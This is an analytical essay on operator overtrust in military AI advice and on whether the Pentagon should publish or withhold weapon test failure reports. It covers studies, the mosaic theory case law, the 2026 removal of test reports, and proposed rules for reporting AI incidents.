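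The same problem affects their finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. If correct advice came in only half the rounds, that figure must include many rounds in which people already had the right answer and kept it, so it is weak evidence that anyone distrusted the machine.

The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public, and more of them were studying science or engineering. They also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Still, comparing American cadets with young people from nine countries cannot show that military training caused the gap.

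*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more deference in two experiments. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked for 650 milliseconds as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall what the mark had been. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

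| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid.

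These rates differ from West Point's partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed. The tasks also differed. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, while the drone participants had only a fading memory. Those who stood by their answers had been more confident in them beforehand. People seem to defer most when they cannot check independently, which is a reason to show operators the evidence behind a recommendation, and to doubt that their approval adds much protection when they see only the machine's conclusion.

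Advisers still seem to influence people even after months of working together. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

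There was no correct answer, so the cadets' changes of answer are not evidence of automation bias. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked repeatedly. The similar results for advice from robots and humans do suggest that part of what looks like trust in machines is a general willingness to take advice.

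In the aircraft and drone tasks, the machine was wrong about half the time. A real weapon may go months without a visible error, which could make its operators less careful than these participants. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Laboratory tasks lasting a few minutes could therefore underestimate the complacency that Hawley observed among Patriot crews.

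### Whether it helps to tell operators about errors

If a failure record made operators distrust a weapon altogether, they might ignore it when it was right. *The role of trust in automation reliance* describes three experiments in which students at an Oklahoma university looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of the army's Fort Sill, with an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless someone had explained why the aid might err. The explanation restored their trust and made them rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

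A bare account of a mistake may therefore lead people to rely on a system too little, while a reassuring explanation may lead them to rely on it too much. A warning for missile crews should probably describe the conditions in which the fault occurs, so that crews know when they can rely on the system.

Error rates alone may not be enough. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people, recruited from a Canadian university, to find naval mines in sonar images. An automated aid drew a box around anything it took for a mine. The researchers used two settings that made the same number of errors but of different kinds:

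| In 100 images, half with a mine | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines missed | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Total errors | 17 | 17 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 87% | 79% |

Half the participants learned the aid's false-alarm rate before they started, and they trusted the aid more than the others did. They also kept a steadier standard for reporting a mine, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid raised more alarms. But informed participants were no better at telling mines from other objects. Overall, participants were right 81% or 82% of the time with the aid and 84% of the time in a later block without it.

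The script's wording may be partly to blame. It gave participants false-alarm rates of 24% or 12% of trials, but these were the rates for images without a mine, so the true rates across all trials were 12% or 6%. It also omitted how often an alarm was correct, which an operator looking at a box on the screen most needs to know.

Test results can change how much people rely on advice, at least among cadets. In the aircraft task, the adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the rates for comparable members of the public were nearly the same (11.7% against 11.4%). In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, the description of extensive testing raised the rate by less than two percentage points. A public test report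 may therefore be more useful to people with training than to a general audience. However, the description in this experiment did not indicate how accurate the adviser was, because the researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was correct.

General warnings look less promising. The robot in the drone experiments introduced itself as fallible, but most people still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. Every participant heard the warning, so the experiments can't show whether it had any effect. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* sets out the argument for having the machine display the reasons for each recommendation. An operator could then judge the advice on those reasons as well as on the machine's past record. This would work only if operators still looked at the reasons after a long run of good advice.

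### What surveys can and cannot show

Public and military attitudes affect whether legislators will fund a weapon after an accident and whether soldiers will use it. The two aircraft studies also asked about attitudes to AI. The West Point cadets and the comparable public had almost the same average trust score (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they differed on particular statements. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

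| Statement about AI | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |

Cadets were also more worried about AI's dangers. Their enthusiasm thus came with doubts about accuracy, which a single trust score would not show. Kahn and colleagues report that respondents in earlier research on military samples similarly trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how it should be used and overseen. Cadets are still students, however, and serving officers who have worked with an unreliable system may think differently.

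These questions concerned AI in general, so the answers do not show how much support autonomous weapons have. The researchers also did not vary whether respondents had heard about an accident, whether a person had approved the shot, or whether the military had published its findings. A survey could describe the same shootdown to everyone and randomly vary those details. This would show whether a military loses less support when it openly reports a mistake than when reporters uncover it, though reactions to a short written description may not last.

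### A direct test of publication

An experiment on whether publication speeds up repairs would have to study the organisations that make the repairs. A defence ministry could run one using records of test failures and near misses that contain no secrets. It would immediately warn every unit and manufacturer that needed a warning. It would then publish a randomly chosen half of the records at once and the rest two years later. Both halves would get the same investigation and internal sharing, so a difference in repairs over those two years would be evidence of the effect of publication.

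Investigators may write differently if they expect the public to read their work. In each half, the ministry could tell some investigators the publication date at the start and others only after they had finished. Comparing their reports would show whether the prospect of early publication makes witnesses less frank or recommendations narrower. Testers who did not know which records were public would check whether each fault was gone. The ministry would also count new reports from each unit, because a drop might mean people were hiding mistakes.

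The trial would need many records. Suppose, as an invented example, that organisations repair 50% of faults within a year after internal sharing alone, and 65% if the record is also public. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half would need about:

7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166 records

The total would be more than 330, and higher if many records concerned the same weapon, since one repair might fix several faults. Fatal shootdowns are far too rare to reach that number. Routine test failures might be common enough, but they attract less attention, and a report that no journalist or legislator reads is unlikely to put pressure on anyone. The ministry would therefore have to track the coverage each record received. Even then, a weak effect for minor faults would not rule out a strong one after a disaster.

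## Evidence on whether adversaries use published records

In such a trial, a defence ministry could count repairs, but it could not easily count how often an enemy used its published records. Adversaries do not announce which documents helped them, and an intelligence service that finds out usually keeps it secret. In July 2026 the Pentagon removed links to 25 years of weapon test reports, saying that adversaries could use AI to find weaknesses by analysing the reports together. Language models can combine scattered facts about people, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used an American test report to carry out an attack.

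### How harmless facts could combine

The best argument for restricting test reports is the aggregation argument, that published facts can be harmless separately but harmful in combination. In an invented example, a test report mentions that a ship's defences performed poorly against several missiles arriving together. A budget document shows that the upgrade is two years late, and a shipyard's newsletter names the ships still waiting for it. An enemy who reads all three would know which ships to attack and how.

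Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, argues that language models make it much easier to infer secrets from published records. Klein, a former chair of the US government's privacy oversight board, was writing about declassified intelligence documents, but most of the reasoning also applies to test reports. Models can find patterns that people miss, and they let a few analysts get through far more text. Many of a model's inferences will be wrong, but an analyst can discard those, and a few correct ones would justify the effort. An adversary could also train a model on stolen classified documents. Nobody can take back a published document, so anything released today also has to be safe against the better models of later years.

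If 25 annual reports each covered 100 weapons, they would contain 2,500 entries, and a reader looking for revealing combinations would have about 3.1 million pairs to compare (2,500 × 2,499 ÷ 2). No intelligence service would assign people to compare them all. But most of those pairs concern unrelated weapons. The entries on any one weapon make only 300 pairs (25 × 24 ÷ 2), which a patient analyst could read without AI. Language models therefore help an enemy less with a weapon it already studies closely than with connections nobody would have thought to look for.

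Klein thinks China and Russia are probably already training models on American disclosures. That is a reasonable assumption, since both countries have capable intelligence services, but Klein gives no documented example.

### The mosaic theory in court

Lawyers call the aggregation argument the mosaic theory. US agencies use it mainly in Freedom of Information Act lawsuits, to justify withholding a record that looks harmless. Midpage's summary of a later case, *Scudder v. Central Intelligence Agency*, lists *Halkin v. Helms* and *CIA v. Sims* among the precedents. According to Just Security, the government has used the theory increasingly often since September 2001.

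David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, analysed the theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005 and explained his objections in an interview with WNYC Studios. He objected that the theory has no natural limit, because almost any fact could become more dangerous in combination with others. He also found it nearly impossible to rebut, because the government claims that unknown adversaries might use the information in some unknown way, and nobody can prove that they won't. Pozen thought this made the theory attractive to agencies whose other grounds for secrecy were weak.

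Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the court let the government close a whole category of deportation hearings to the public after the September 11 attacks, without looking at what each hearing might reveal. Pozen agreed that judges should defer to security experts when a claim is plausible, but he thought they should still review it. He preferred *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a reporter had asked for summary statistics on searches that the FBI carries out without immediately telling the target. The government argued that criminals could use the figures to adapt. The court analysed that claim itself, found it too weak and ordered the release.

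As of 2005, *Gerstein* was the only Freedom of Information Act case that the government had lost on the mosaic theory, which holds that harmless facts can become harmful when combined. Pozen noted that the government wins most national-security cases anyway, so this record is not strong support for the theory. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, writes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that agencies usually use it to argue for taking some action. The theory shows that harmless facts can combine in this way, not that the particular facts in a given case will.

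Outsiders have also had trouble learning how agencies apply the mosaic theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), an appeals court ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained its response to a man's request for records about its own use of the theory. This kind of secrecy can extend even to published work, as when the Pentagon tried in 1992 to treat an article Theodore Postol had published as classified.

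These precedents give limited support to restrictions on test reports. The Justice Department cites rulings that the act's national-security exemption protects properly classified information, but these reports are unclassified. If someone sued for them, the Pentagon would have to classify them or find another exemption to withhold them. In 2026 the Pentagon used the aggregation argument to justify an administrative decision about its own website, so it did not have to persuade a judge.

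### From paper copies to a restricted version

The Pentagon first took the test office's annual reports offline after the attacks of September 2001, citing a need to limit their circulation. The removal was brief, and officials still gave paper copies to news organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The public could therefore learn the main findings from the press.

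The office next restricted the report's content. In December 2021 its acting director, Raymond O'Toole, announced that that year's report would have a public version and a longer one for Congress and the Pentagon, marked as controlled unclassified information. He said the longer version contained details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns*. Pentagon lawyers had told him this satisfied the law, though he conceded that it did not really meet the law's spirit.

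O'Toole also said that the armed services, not his office, decided what to restrict, so readers might find a type of information on one weapon and not on another. This inconsistency weakens the security case for the restrictions, because a type of detail that helps an enemy should be dangerous to release for every comparable weapon. The services also had an interest in hiding bad results, since they were asking Congress for money for the weapons.

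The public version came out in January 2022 with material missing on 22 programmes. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary that the restriction would be "abused to avoid disclosure of failures", according to Defense News' *Censoring weapons tests risks troops' lives, says Warren* (2022). Twelve organisations from across the political spectrum objected in a letter published by R Street (2022) that a third category was unnecessary, because the law already let the office put anything an adversary could exploit into a classified annex.

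Unlike a classified annex, the controlled version could be read by people without a security clearance. Nickolas Guertin, who took over the office, argued that having two versions had allowed it to tell Congress and the Pentagon more. But he returned to a single public report in January 2023 after consulting Congress. He said that this complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges*), but did not say that the withheld details had become harmless.

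### The removal of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of annual reports, about a year after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the office's staff. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now needed a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to its personnel and some contractors after a background check. At her 2025 nomination hearing, Henninger had promised Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

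POGO found that the office had deleted the links to the reports but that many of the files were still on the Pentagon's public website on 17 August. Anyone with a file's address or a search engine could download them. POGO then posted its own copies. Foreign intelligence services had also had up to 25 years to save the reports, so removing the links probably did little to stop them and mostly inconvenienced ordinary readers. The restriction would protect more if it also covered future reports, because adversaries would not already have copies.

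Critics say the removal was illegal. POGO points to the requirement that the office send Congress a version of its annual report with no limits on distribution. A 2011 law also requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a publicly accessible website. Greg Williams of POGO told Bloomberg that he did not see how the Pentagon could get around this wording without going to Congress.

The Pentagon could not justify removing the newer reports by arguing that the 2011 law does not cover older ones. Pointing out that the files were still online in August would help its legal case but weaken its security case, because anyone could have downloaded them.

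Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the Pentagon to answer their committees by 26 August, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had reversed its decision. Democrats won the midterm elections, and their senior members on most of the armed services subcommittees are expected to become chairs in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Warren and Norcross are both senior subcommittee members, so they may soon have more influence. The office usually publishes its annual report early in the year, so the new Congress will soon learn whether the next one will be public.

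### The withheld F-35 audit

The Pentagon also restricted a report by GAO, which has reviewed the F-35 fighter programme every year since 2005. Defence officials decided that its review of 25 June 2026 contained controlled unclassified information, so the public could see only the title. A GAO director said this had never happened to any of the agency's acquisition reviews, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). The four congressional defence committees received the review. The F-35 has a pilot, but officials could apply the same label to a review of an autonomous drone.

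In the same month, GAO published *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a different audit of the same aircraft. It shows that the share of time an American F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. It lists a lack of spare parts as one of the problems. An enemy planning a war would want to know how many jets could fly, perhaps more than it would want an update on production. The withheld audit may contain something much more sensitive, but restricting all of it prevents outsiders from judging whether the Pentagon applied a consistent standard.

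Allies that fly or are buying the F-35 also had trouble getting the audit. Britain had not seen it by September, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). In November, Canada's defence department would not tell a reporter whether it had received a copy (Pugliese, 2026, *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*). The Pentagon has said that defence partners can still read the test office's reports, but restricting public access can also keep information from friendly governments.

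### That a weapon fails, why, and how to make it fail

A failure record can reveal that a weapon fails, why it fails, or how an enemy could make it fail. Arguments about secrecy often treat all three as equally dangerous. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs' performance, flaws* lists what the office moved out of the public version of the 2021 report, which makes it possible to sort the missing material into these three kinds. The sorting below is approximate because outsiders know the missing passages only from short descriptions.

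| Kind of content | Examples withheld from the public 2021 report |
|---|---|
| That a weapon fails | The reliability of the CH-53K helicopter; whether modified Stryker armoured vehicles are effective |
| Why it fails or is late | Details of delays in testing the Fire Scout drone on ships; some recommendations for an uncrewed minesweeping boat |
| How to make it fail | How well the aircraft carrier Ford's combat system detects, tracks and defeats threats; the CMV-22B transport aircraft's vulnerability to weapons |
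| None of these | Details of an Air Force operations centre upgrade that testers had found effective |

The case for secrecy is strong for the Ford's combat system, since an enemy could choose missiles that it handles badly. The case is much weaker for the helicopter's reliability, because an enemy can do little to make the gearbox wear out faster, and both commanders and the legislators who fund the helicopter need to know how often it breaks down.

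The full report of January 2023 mostly described failures and their causes. In one test, soldiers using their existing equipment consistently did better than those wearing the Army's new combat goggles. Most of the soldiers reported symptoms such as dizziness or headaches, and complained that the goggles made it hard to tell friend from foe. The report also described the F-35's new software as "immature, deficient, and insufficiently tested". These findings would help an engineer or a budget committee more than an enemy, although an enemy who knew that the goggles performed poorly in low light might choose to attack then.

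An enemy who learns why a weapon fails can sometimes work out how to make it fail. In 1991, a clock error caused Patriot batteries to lose track of Scuds after about 20 hours of continuous running, so an enemy who knew this would have wanted to attack a battery that had not restarted for a day. Iraq would still have had to guess when the crew had last restarted it. Flaws in machine learning systems can be easier to exploit. If testers published that a drone's software had been trained on too few pictures of vehicles in snow, an enemy would know to park its tanks in snow without any further research. Testers could instead report that the training data was poor without mentioning snow.

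### What an opponent learns in combat

Once fighting starts, an enemy often discovers failures on its own. Russian units see Ukrainian drones miss, even if they do not always know the cause. They can also learn how to make drones miss by changing the frequency of their jammers and watching what happens. In Swire's model, this kind of repeated probing is a reason not to rely on secrecy. An experienced opponent therefore learns little from a report that a drone often misses, but an explanation of the cause could save it weeks of trial and error.

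In peacetime the enemy has not fought the weapon, so even a plain statement that it fails gives them new information. Poor readiness figures could also make an attack look easier to win. These are real drawbacks of publishing test results between wars for weapons whose faults take years to repair. But in peacetime the military also has time to repair the faults, and legislators can still refuse to buy more of the weapons.

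### Congressman May and the depth charges

The most famous American example of a damaging disclosure concerns an enemy's weapon. In June 1943 Andrew May, chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee, returned from a tour of the Pacific and told reporters that American submarines were surviving partly because Japanese depth charges exploded at too shallow a depth. Newspapers printed the remark. Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the US submarine force in the Pacific, later estimated that the disclosure had led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 men.

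Lockwood's estimate would make May's remark responsible for almost a fifth of the 52 American submarine losses in the war. To confirm it, a historian would have to show that Japanese crews set their depth charges deeper because of the newspaper reports, and that this change sank ten submarines that would otherwise have escaped. Japan had other ways to learn that its charges were set too shallow. Its crews could see that submarines survived their attacks, and it could question captured American submariners. Japan also improved its escorts and depth charges as the war went on, which would have raised American losses even without May's remark.

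The case is still a good warning against publishing information that an adversary can use quickly and easily. May revealed how to defeat the submarines, and Japanese crews could use this information on their next patrol at almost no cost. A finding that a missile battery needs better-trained operators does not give an adversary this kind of information.

### Who reads American reports

In a 1991 textbook, Chinese intelligence specialists Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao explained how to collect information about foreign defence technology from open publications, and claimed that such sources could meet about 80% of China's needs. The book is good evidence that Chinese specialists collected American material systematically long before language models. But most of what they wanted would have helped China build its own weapons, and an intelligence service that stores an American test report may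 never find a way to use it in combat.

When the Pentagon withheld the new F-35 audit, the Russian daily Kommersant repeated GAO's earlier public findings that the programme's estimated cost had risen by 44% in five years and that the jets were missing their readiness targets. It also wrongly claimed that developing the fighter cost $1.6 trillion a year, which is roughly the estimate for the whole programme over its lifetime. The article shows that Russian journalists used GAO's findings and that withholding the new audit drew attention to the old ones, but not that Russia's armed forces learned anything from them.

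### Tests of language models

The Pentagon's claim about AI is easier to test than claims about foreign spies, because researchers can give a model public documents and see what it works out. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) anticipated that future models might combine data to reveal a secret, such as a military strategy, but said further work was needed to establish how likely that was.

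The clearest demonstration since then is *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which describes a system that extracts clues about identity from anonymous posts, searches for possible matches and reasons about the best ones. The system found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. This supports the Pentagon's general claim that AI can combine harmless-looking text with little effort. But the people in these tests had written enough to be identified, while the public record may not contain the facts about a weapon's weakness.

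Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates these two possibilities. The study asked six systems, four of them language models, up to 128 questions about each of 16 invented companies, using only the companies' public documents. A system can answer correctly because the documents support the answer or because it guesses well:

Score = (share of answers the documents support × accuracy on those answers) + lucky guesses

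If documents supported 40% of the answers and a model found three-quarters of those answers, it would earn 30 points out of 100. Another 20 points from lucky guesses would raise its score to 50%, and someone who looked only at the total would greatly overestimate how much the documents had revealed. In the actual test, there were 56 questions out of 128 that none of the six systems ever answered correctly. Always guessing the most common answer earned 479 of 1,842 possible points, or 26%, and such guesses accounted for most of every system's score.

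Invented companies are a poor substitute for weapons, and better models might answer some of the 56 questions. The distinction between specific and general weaknesses still matters for judging claims about AI, because a model's confident-sounding list of a missile's weaknesses may contain only problems that most missiles have.

Tests closer to military secrets have not solved this problem. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous answers from language models, includes questions about military bases, troop strength and classified capabilities that a reader might infer from public data. Its graders cannot check whether every detail is true, so they score whether an answer appears to release sensitive information, and a model could be marked down for inventing a secret. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for analysing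 public information, found that few studies had used real intelligence data. It also reports that a freely available model did nearly as well as a commercial one on one task, so a foreign intelligence service could do such work on its own computers without an American company noticing.

The Pentagon could run a much better test because it has the classified findings. It could give one copy of a model the 25 years of public reports and another copy no reports, ask both to name the weaknesses of particular weapons, and check their answers against those findings. If the first copy did much better, the removal would have some justification. The comparison would also show which reports caused the difference, so the office could restrict those and leave the rest online. The Pentagon would have to repeat the test as models improved.

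### What redaction and delay protect

Redaction works best when it removes the details that an enemy needs and leaves the finding. The usual method is to cover words with black boxes, but Klein notes that the surrounding text and the size of the box, which shows roughly how long the missing words are, can help an AI model guess them. Two Canadian oversight bodies instead replace sensitive passages with a short general description in square brackets. Because readers can no longer see the original document, Klein recommends that the body that wrote the report also write these descriptions, and that the security agency only check them. For a test report, that would keep a military service from softening criticism of its own weapon.

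Al Ameen tested a similar idea by replacing exact statements with vaguer ones that were still true. When a fact appeared in only one place, the substitution hid it from all four language models and took 40% less editing than deletion. A test office could report that a radar had trouble with some low-flying targets without giving the height. This protects less when a manufacturer's brochure or a budget document gives the height, since the test office cannot edit those.

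William Colby, a former director of the CIA, proposed a broader rule of releasing the politically important facts and withholding technical detail that the public does not need for its decisions. For weapons, that would mean publishing that a weapon fails and usually why, but not how to make it fail. Klein doubts that officials would keep to this distinction, because they would be tempted to treat doubtful cases as secret. The 2021 report partly supports that doubt, since the services withheld information about a helicopter's reliability as well as a warship's defences.

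Delaying publication can keep a flaw from adversaries until someone repairs it. GAO published the exact size of Patriot's clock error in 1992, a year after the Army had installed new software, when Iraq could no longer have exploited the error. Auditors can also combine delay with redaction. GAO issued a classified audit of American munitions stocks on 24 September 2026 and a public version later, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says*. Delay is harder to justify when nobody is repairing the flaw. The Army left gaps in Patriot crews' training for more than a decade, and a rule that kept every unrepaired fault secret would have hidden those gaps throughout.

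### How much the silence proves

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that publishing test reports is safe. An adversary that had found a useful weakness would hide its discovery until it could use it, and American officials who learned of this would probably classify the information to protect their source. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone might start out thinking it equally likely that an adversary has or has not exploited a published test report. If the public would hear about such a case only one time in five, hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 50% to:

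(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The lack of examples from the Pentagon itself is a little more informative. Each time it restricted the reports, it had a strong reason to give an example, and it could have described one in general terms. Instead, O'Toole talked about what adversaries should not have, and the 2026 statement described what they could do. The Pentagon may know of cases that it cannot describe in public at all, but it could still describe them to the armed services committees in a closed session. Legislators could then weigh the harm against the value of the reports without telling an adversary anything new.

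## Rules on reporting failures: what must be told, to whom, and what is protected

Rules set before a failure partly determine whether legislators or the public see a record of it. The most developed rules are in American military aviation, where investigators promise some witnesses confidentiality and the public gets a separate report. Congress has required the Pentagon to report on its autonomous weapons policy and any exceptions to it. As of 5 December 2026, proposals to make the Pentagon collect and report failures of military AI had not become law.

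### Two investigations of one crash

The Air Force's safety board tries to prevent future crashes, so it needs people to admit mistakes. A pilot, a mechanic or a manufacturer's engineer can speak to the board under a promise that the Air Force will not use the statement to punish anyone or hand it over for a lawsuit. The accident board, which writes for families, courts and the press, has to interview the witnesses again without that promise. A pilot might admit to the safety board that she skipped a checklist but refuse to tell the accident board. The Air Force could still improve the checklist, though the public report might not explain the change.

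The courts accepted this arrangement in two main steps. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the survivor of a bomber crash sought the Air Force's investigation report for a lawsuit against a manufacturer. A federal appeals court protected the confidential testimony and any conclusions based on it, but allowed the release of mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage because this would not discourage future witnesses. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the makers of a pilot's ejection equipment filed a freedom-of-information request for statements to safety investigators. The Supreme Court ruled that people could not use such a request to get statements that were protected from disclosure in a lawsuit.

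The public report can include the investigators' opinion about what caused a crash, but the statute on aircraft accident investigations bars courts from treating that opinion as evidence in a case arising from the crash. The accident board can therefore name a cause without deciding who is legally liable.

An older case shows how secrecy can hide negligence. After a B-29 crashed in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, the widows of three civilians on board sued, and the Air Force refused to release its accident report on security grounds. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. One victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment but showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. An appeals court declined to reopen the case in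 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have wanted to protect information about the B-29 itself. The widows would still have learned about the heat shields if the Air Force had released a factual report with the sensitive passages removed.

Little direct evidence shows whether promising confidentiality makes flying safer. Military accident rates fell greatly after the Second World War, but engines, simulators and maintenance also improved. The safety investigation of the 2025 drone boat accident off California led to repairs, but the investigators might have learned what the operator had done without promising confidentiality.

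The Air Force could test whether confidentiality makes witnesses more candid, because the same witnesses often speak to both the safety board and the accident board. Its safety specialists could count how often a witness told the safety board something important that the accident board never heard, and publish only the totals. If the two sets of interviews rarely differed, the case for confidentiality would be much weaker.

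This system only partly fits automated weapons. The statute covers accidents involving military aircraft, which can include drones but not a missile battery or targeting software that makes a mistake on its own. As more of the evidence comes from software logs, the fear of silencing witnesses becomes a weaker reason for secrecy, although the logs may reveal information an enemy could use.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

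Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, and it concentrates on preventing failures. The first version, from November 2012, was meant to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires testers to check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more instructions. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must check it again. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls easily, and training must cover its limitations.

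The directive also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not approve each target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who told reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each attack, because the directive allows autonomous weapon systems.

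Some weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need". The test office belongs to the group that advises the three officials. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the officials' decisions, so the public cannot know how many weapons they have rejected or why.

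The senior review also leaves out many of the weapons with the best-known accidents. The directive exempts from this review operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks, which is roughly how Patriot and Aegis work. These weapons still have to meet the requirements for testing and human judgment. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as the decision-support software Maven.

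Only circumstantial evidence connects the directive to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, since the directive does not attribute any requirement to a particular accident. Its requirement for understandable controls resembles what investigators recommended, and Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, later wrote about Patriot's accidents in his study of operational risk. For the 2023 revision, the Pentagon cited advances in technology and changes in its own structure and in the security environment, but not accidents, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

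The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

### What Congress already requires

Since December 2023, Congress has used three annual defence acts to learn more about how the Pentagon applies the directive. The information goes to the congressional defence committees, meaning the armed services committees and the appropriations panels that handle military spending.

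| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell the committees | Deadline | Must it tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days | No |
| 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed | Every year through 2029 | No |
| 2026 | Any waiver, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days | No |

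The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. An unclassified notice is easier for legislators to discuss openly, but it is not automatically public. The Pentagon could mark it as controlled information, as it did with GAO's 2026 audit of the F-35.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Pentagon must tell the committees how long it expects a waiver to last, but not whether it later extends the waiver. A waiver with no end date could therefore continue for years after a single notice. They suggest requiring the Pentagon to report each extension and to give regular updates on waivers with no end date.

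None of these three duties specifically covers failures, which is a larger gap. Suppose the Pentagon waived the review for a new drone and the drone then attacked friendly troops. The committees should already know about the waiver, and the next annual report should list the drone if the Pentagon had deployed it. But these rules would not require the Pentagon to report the attack or explain its cause. Legislators might learn about it from the test office, an investigation they requested or the press.

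### A reporting system for AI failures

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a remedy in its part of the 2027 defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The draft would require people across the Pentagon to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to one designated official.

An incident would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, and a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions. It would also include a near miss, in which the system could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Near misses, like the Gettysburg's second shot, are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults.

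The official would decide whether each problem needed a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For a department-wide problem, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct it and confirm that the remedies were in place before continuing to use the system in operations. This is stricter than the rules for Patriot's training faults, which nobody outside the training command could force the Army to fix. But the official could avoid the strictest requirements by classifying a problem as local.

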